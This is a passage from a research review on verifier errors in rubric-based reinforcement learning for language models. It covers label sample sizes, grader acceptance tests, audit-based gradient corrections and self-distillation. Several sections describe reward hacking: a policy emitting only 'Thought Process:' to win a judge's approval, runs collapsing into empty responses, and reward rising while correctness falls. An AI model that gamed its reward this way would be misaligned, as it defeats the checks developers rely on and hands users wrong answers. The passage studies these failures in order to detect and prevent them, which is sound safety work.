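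False accepts should be measured separately because a policy is rewarded for causing them. The weak and strong verifiers that Mahmoud and colleagues compared had similar macro-F1 scores but gave very different amounts of false credit. For criteria with negative weights, false rejects should be measured instead, because those are the errors that raise the policy's reward.

Labels also go out of date. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a verifier that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. The cited study didn't train a policy against the verifier, but a policy that improves during training could cause a similar decline. Some policies have begun to exploit a judge within about 100 steps, so labelling only at the start and end could miss when the exploitation began. Signals that are easier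 to collect than labels, such as the exploitation rate or the policy's own probabilities, can help a developer decide when to collect new labels early.

### How many labels

Estimating a rate $p$ to within a margin $d$ at 95% confidence takes about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

independent labels. For an accuracy of 90% and a margin of 3 points, this is 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1/0.03², or about 384.

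Measuring false accepts takes more labels because only unmet criteria can produce them. If the verifier wrongly accepts about 10% of unmet criteria, measuring that rate to within 3 percentage points takes 384 unmet criteria. When responses fail a fifth of their criteria, people must label about 1,920 criteria to find 384 unmet ones. This would cost $19,200 at the $10 per case that Peng and colleagues paid for two independent labels. A 5-point margin would require labeling only about 690 criteria. The cost rises as the policy improves because unmet criteria become rarer. When responses fail only one criterion in 20, the 3-point margin requires labeling 7,680 criteria.

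A cheaper option is to measure the share of "met" verdicts that are wrong. Experts then check only the criteria the verifier has already marked as met, and 384 labels are enough if the share is near 10%. But this share changes with the policy even when the verifier's error rates don't. For the selective verifier, it is about 30% when responses meet half of their criteria and about 10% when they meet 80%.

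These calculations assume that errors are independent, but one confusing passage can mislead a verifier on several criteria. Survey statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by the *design effect*, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of relevant labels per response and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each response has 25 criteria, the relevant labels are the five unmet ones ($m = 5$), and the correlation is 0.2. The design effect is then 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, so the developer needs about 3,460 labels instead of 1,920.

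A verifier's errors can also be correlated across responses to the same prompt. Xin (2026) studied this in rule-based answer checkers in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* Gupta and Joshi give the correlation as 0.53 across eight responses, and note that it may arise partly because some prompts are harder than others. At that level, eight labelled responses to one prompt give about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, so it is better to label one response to each of many prompts.

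### An acceptance rule in use

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* accepts a grader if its macro-F1 reaches the physicians' lower quartile or its 95% interval includes the physicians' average. Three physicians judged 1,296 criteria on responses to 159 cases. The grader, gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.930 against their majority verdict (95% interval 0.915 to 0.945). Each physician was scored against a reference that excluded their own verdicts, and the three scores were 0.883, 0.913 and 0.918. The lower quartile of those scores is about 0.898 by the usual interpolation, so the grader passed easily.

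This is good evidence that the grader can score that benchmark, but weaker evidence that it would work as a training reward. All the responses came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the paper doesn't give a false-accept rate. The published figures imply 71 wrong verdicts, with roughly 20 of one kind and 50 of the other. We can't tell whether false accepts or false rejects are more common, because accuracy, F1 and kappa would be the same if the two counts were swapped.

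The rule also does little to protect the most important criteria, which list safety-critical errors such as altering a patient's test results. A response that contains one of these errors gets no points for the case. On these criteria, the grader scored 0.906 and the physicians averaged 0.930. If the rule applied to these criteria alone, the grader would fall just below the lower quartile of about 0.911, but it would still pass because its interval of 0.825 to 0.970 includes the physicians' average. The interval is so wide because there were few such errors, and the grader and the physicians' majority agreed on only 14.

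A verifier that matches the lower quartile of physicians is therefore not reliable enough to provide a training reward, even when the physicians are good. Its occasional oversights have little effect on a benchmark's average, but a policy can learn to exploit them.

Statisticians have a stricter kind of rule, the non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that a replacement is no worse than the original by more than a set margin. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed such a test for replacing human graders with a model, but the same people had to label every item. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed that requirement. Their test works as follows:

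1. Draw a random sample of the items, with replacement, and several human labels for each.
2. Replace one human label per item with the model's label.
3. Measure agreement in the all-human panel and in the mixed panel.
4. Repeat this many times. The model passes if the mixed panel's agreement, plus a margin, exceeds the human panel's in at least 95% of the repeats.

The default margin is a tenth of the human panel's disagreement. If the human panel's agreement is 0.60, its disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panel's agreement has to stay above 0.56. A small sample makes the results vary more. It also makes this test harder to pass but the clinical rule's second condition easier to meet.

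Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 35.3% of 201 combinations with the default prompt, and in 47.3% when each used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough for the test. But it needs at least three human labels per item, so most HealthBench cases, which have two, would not qualify. It also measures only overall agreement, so a lenient judge could pass.

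A rule for using a verifier as a training reward should limit false accepts directly, for example by requiring the upper end of the 95% interval for the false-accept rate to be below 10%. A verifier that wrongly accepts 25 of 384 unmet criteria (6.5%) would pass because its interval ends at about 9%, while one that wrongly accepts 35 (9.1%) would fail because its interval reaches 12%.

The right limit on the share of unmet criteria a verifier accepts is uncertain. A limit of 10% would have separated the two verifiers that Mahmoud and colleagues compared, since in each field the weak one accepted about 14% or more and the strong one about 8% or less. But even a low rate is unsafe if the policy can learn to cause the errors.

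### When errors average out

Random errors mostly average out, as Plesner and colleagues found when they reversed test results. Such errors multiply the average learning signal by Youden's J, so learning slows as J falls, stops when J is 0, and reverses when J is negative. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions reduced J to 0.2, but Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed.

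Averaging out random errors takes time, and some training runs are too short or too unstable for it to work. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed, even though J was 0.4. In another study, with a fixed training length and a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points.

Errors that always affect the same questions don't average out, but a policy can't spread them to other questions by changing how it writes. One study replaced correct answers in the training data with the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A rubric verifier that always misreads one prompt's criterion would probably do similarly limited damage.

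The worst errors are false accepts that the policy can learn to trigger. One judge accepted responses consisting only of a stock opening, "Thought Process:", and eventually 94% of the policy's outputs contained nothing else. With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty responses.

A developer can look for such triggers before training by giving the verifier empty responses, stock openings and self-praise. In one study, researchers searched for triggers and fine-tuned the judges to reject them. This prevented all eight collapses that false accepts had caused, but a new search found other triggers that the fine-tuned judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. The search is therefore worth repeating after each fix.

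Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, and 44 of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. The evidence supports the distinction between these kinds of error better than it supports any particular safe error rate for a rubric verifier.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse training with a verifier that accepts or rejects whole responses. They assume the verifier accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. If $p$ is the share of the policy's responses that the verifier accepts and $q$ is the share of accepted responses that are wrong, the average reward is $p$ and the share of correct responses is $p(1-q)$.

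They prove that training raises reward while lowering correctness if, and only if, at some moment

$$p\dot{q} > (1-q)\dot{p}$$

where a dot means the rate of change. The left side is the correctness lost as wrong responses make up more of the accepted ones. The right side is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more responses overall. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of responses and 20% of those are wrong, so 48% of all responses are correct. If these figures rise to 70% and 35%, the reward has gone up by ten points but only 45.5% of responses are correct.

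The share of wrong responses can grow because all responses depend on the same model parameters, so an update that makes correct responses more likely may also make wrongly accepted ones more likely. Training also tends to favour wrong responses more strongly as they earn more of the reward. In simulations where the verifier initially accepted two thirds of responses, correctness rose throughout when 10% of the accepted responses were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were, and fell throughout when half were.

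The training record alone can't guarantee that a developer will notice when a verifier accepts wrong responses. Suppose all the responses a verifier accepts are correct in one case, and 40% of them are wrong in another. If the verifier gives the same verdicts in both cases, the policy receives the same updates, and every log and probability is the same, so an alarm based only on those records would go off in both cases or in neither. Moya and colleagues note that some knowledge of the task can rule out one of the cases, so warning signs may still work in practice. But a guarantee requires information about correctness from outside the verifier.

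### Correcting training with audits

Moya and colleagues get that information from *audits*, which are correct labels for some of the responses that the verifier accepted. They use the audits to adjust each training step:

1. Estimate $h$, the direction of change in the model's parameters that makes wrongly accepted responses more likely.
2. Estimate $g$, the direction that raises the verifier's reward fastest.
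3. Remove the part of $h$ that lies along $g$, and move the parameters in the opposite direction to what remains.

The remaining part is

$$v = h - \frac{g \cdot h}{\lVert g \rVert^2} \, g$$

For example, if $g = (1, 0)$ and $h = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $v = (0, 0.8)$. Moving against $v$ makes wrong responses less likely and, to a first approximation, doesn't change how fast the acceptance rate grows. Every accepted response is either correct or wrong, so reducing the wrong ones increases the correct ones by the same amount. If the developer audits only a quarter of accepted responses, each error found counts four times in the estimate of $h$.

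To test the correction, Moya and colleagues trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits. The verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt included a hint with a correct last pair but an error in an earlier pair, so copying the hint earned a reward for a wrong answer.

| Training | Average audits per run | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
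| Before reinforcement learning | – | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Verifier's reward only | 0 | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| With correction, all accepted responses audited | 293 | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| With correction, a quarter audited | 72 | 99.5% | 95.2% |

A simpler correction that moved against the whole of $h$ had a similar final result, with 98.4% correct under full auditing and 96.1% with a quarter audited. Removing the part of $h$ along $g$ mainly sped up early progress. The audits seem to account for most of the final result.

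Seventy-two audits were enough partly because each run had only 320 responses. One pass through a set of 20,000 prompts used by Gunjal and colleagues, with 16 responses per prompt, would produce 320,000. If the verifier accepted half of them, auditing a quarter of those would take 40,000 judgements. The experiment also had perfect labels and one obvious way to cheat, whereas experts disagree about rubrics and a policy may exploit several weaknesses at once.

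Arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues also suggest that occasional checks may not be enough. Using a correct verifier on every tenth step let policies recover when their learning would otherwise have stalled, but preventing a collapse required one on every second step.

### Training without a verifier

Another option is to remove the verifier from training altogether. Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, use two copies of the same model. The student reads only the prompt and writes a response. The teacher, whose parameters never change, reads the prompt and the rubric and assigns probabilities to each possible next token at every point in the student's response. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

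$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(\pi_S(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t}),\; \pi_T(\cdot \mid q, R, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $q$ is the prompt, $R$ the rubric, $y_{<t}$ the response so far and $T$ its length in tokens. $D$ measures the difference between the student's probabilities $\pi_S$ and the teacher's $\pi_T$.

Suppose a criterion requires advice on how often to measure blood pressure. After the student writes "Measure it at home", the teacher might give "twice" a high probability as the next word, while the student gives a full stop a higher probability than "twice". Training makes the student more likely to write "twice", and over many prompts it may learn to include such details without seeing a rubric.

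The method depends on the model being able to use a rubric. The original models scored 31 to 46 points higher when they had one, and distillation recovered about 20% of that gap in medicine and 11% in science. Averaged over four models and two tests in each field, distillation raised scores by 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO with a judge. Distillation also avoided about a million judge calls in medicine and 1.6 million in science.

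On HealthBench, though, which tested the medical models on prompts from outside the training collection, GRPO gained more than distillation (an average of 4.8 points compared with 3.4). The judge for GRPO was GPT-4o-mini, the weak verifier in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues. When Rezaei and colleagues replaced it with gpt-oss-120b for one of the models, GRPO almost matched distillation in medicine (36.7 compared with 36.8) and beat it in science (39.2 compared with 35.9).

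Distillation may still reduce some harm from judge-based training. A language model checked the medical claims in one model's HealthBench responses. Before training, each response had about 16 claims, of which 30.5%, or about five, were false. After GRPO, each had 38 claims, of which 45.1%, or about 17, were false. After distillation, each had 26 claims, of which 35.1%, or about nine, were false.

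Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *RELAY*, compared distillation with GRPO using a stronger training judge, Qwen3.8-27B. GPT-5.1 graded the final responses.

| Model and test | Original | Distillation alone | GRPO | Both (RELAY) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, medicine | 34.9 | 40.2 | 42.2 | 46.8 |
| 1.7B, science | 47.8 | 49.3 | 52.8 | 57.0 |
| 4B, medicine | 48.6 | 56.1 | 58.4 | 64.4 |
| 4B, science | 62.6 | 63.3 | 68.4 | 69.8 |
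| 1.7B, HealthBench | 21.9 | 18.8 | 23.9 | 29.3 |
| 4B, HealthBench | 33.8 | 29.2 | 39.5 | 42.6 |

Distillation alone did worse than GRPO on every test in the table and left the models worse than the originals on HealthBench. RELAY did best by combining the two. It uses the teacher for responses that score above their group's average and for low-scoring ones that give GRPO little or nothing to learn from. Once the student stops getting much closer to the teacher, RELAY drops the teacher and continues with GRPO, so it still needs a verifier.

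Distillation also needs a rubric for every training prompt. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) trains a model to write one from the question alone, with guidance from a teacher that also sees a reference answer. If the rubric omits something important, the student may never learn it.

Evaluating a trained policy can require a verifier even when training it does not. Rezaei and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to grade the trained policies and to choose which saved version of each to report. Choosing among about ten versions of a medical policy gives the policy far less opportunity to exploit the judge than rewarding every response would. But the comparison between GRPO and distillation still depends on how accurately GPT-5.4 grades responses from both. In the best-scoring versions, Qwen2.5 policies trained with GRPO wrote responses 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as those from policies trained by distillation,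 so a judge that was too lenient with long answers could make the two methods look equal when distillation was better. Checking for this would require people to label responses from both policies without knowing which method had produced them.
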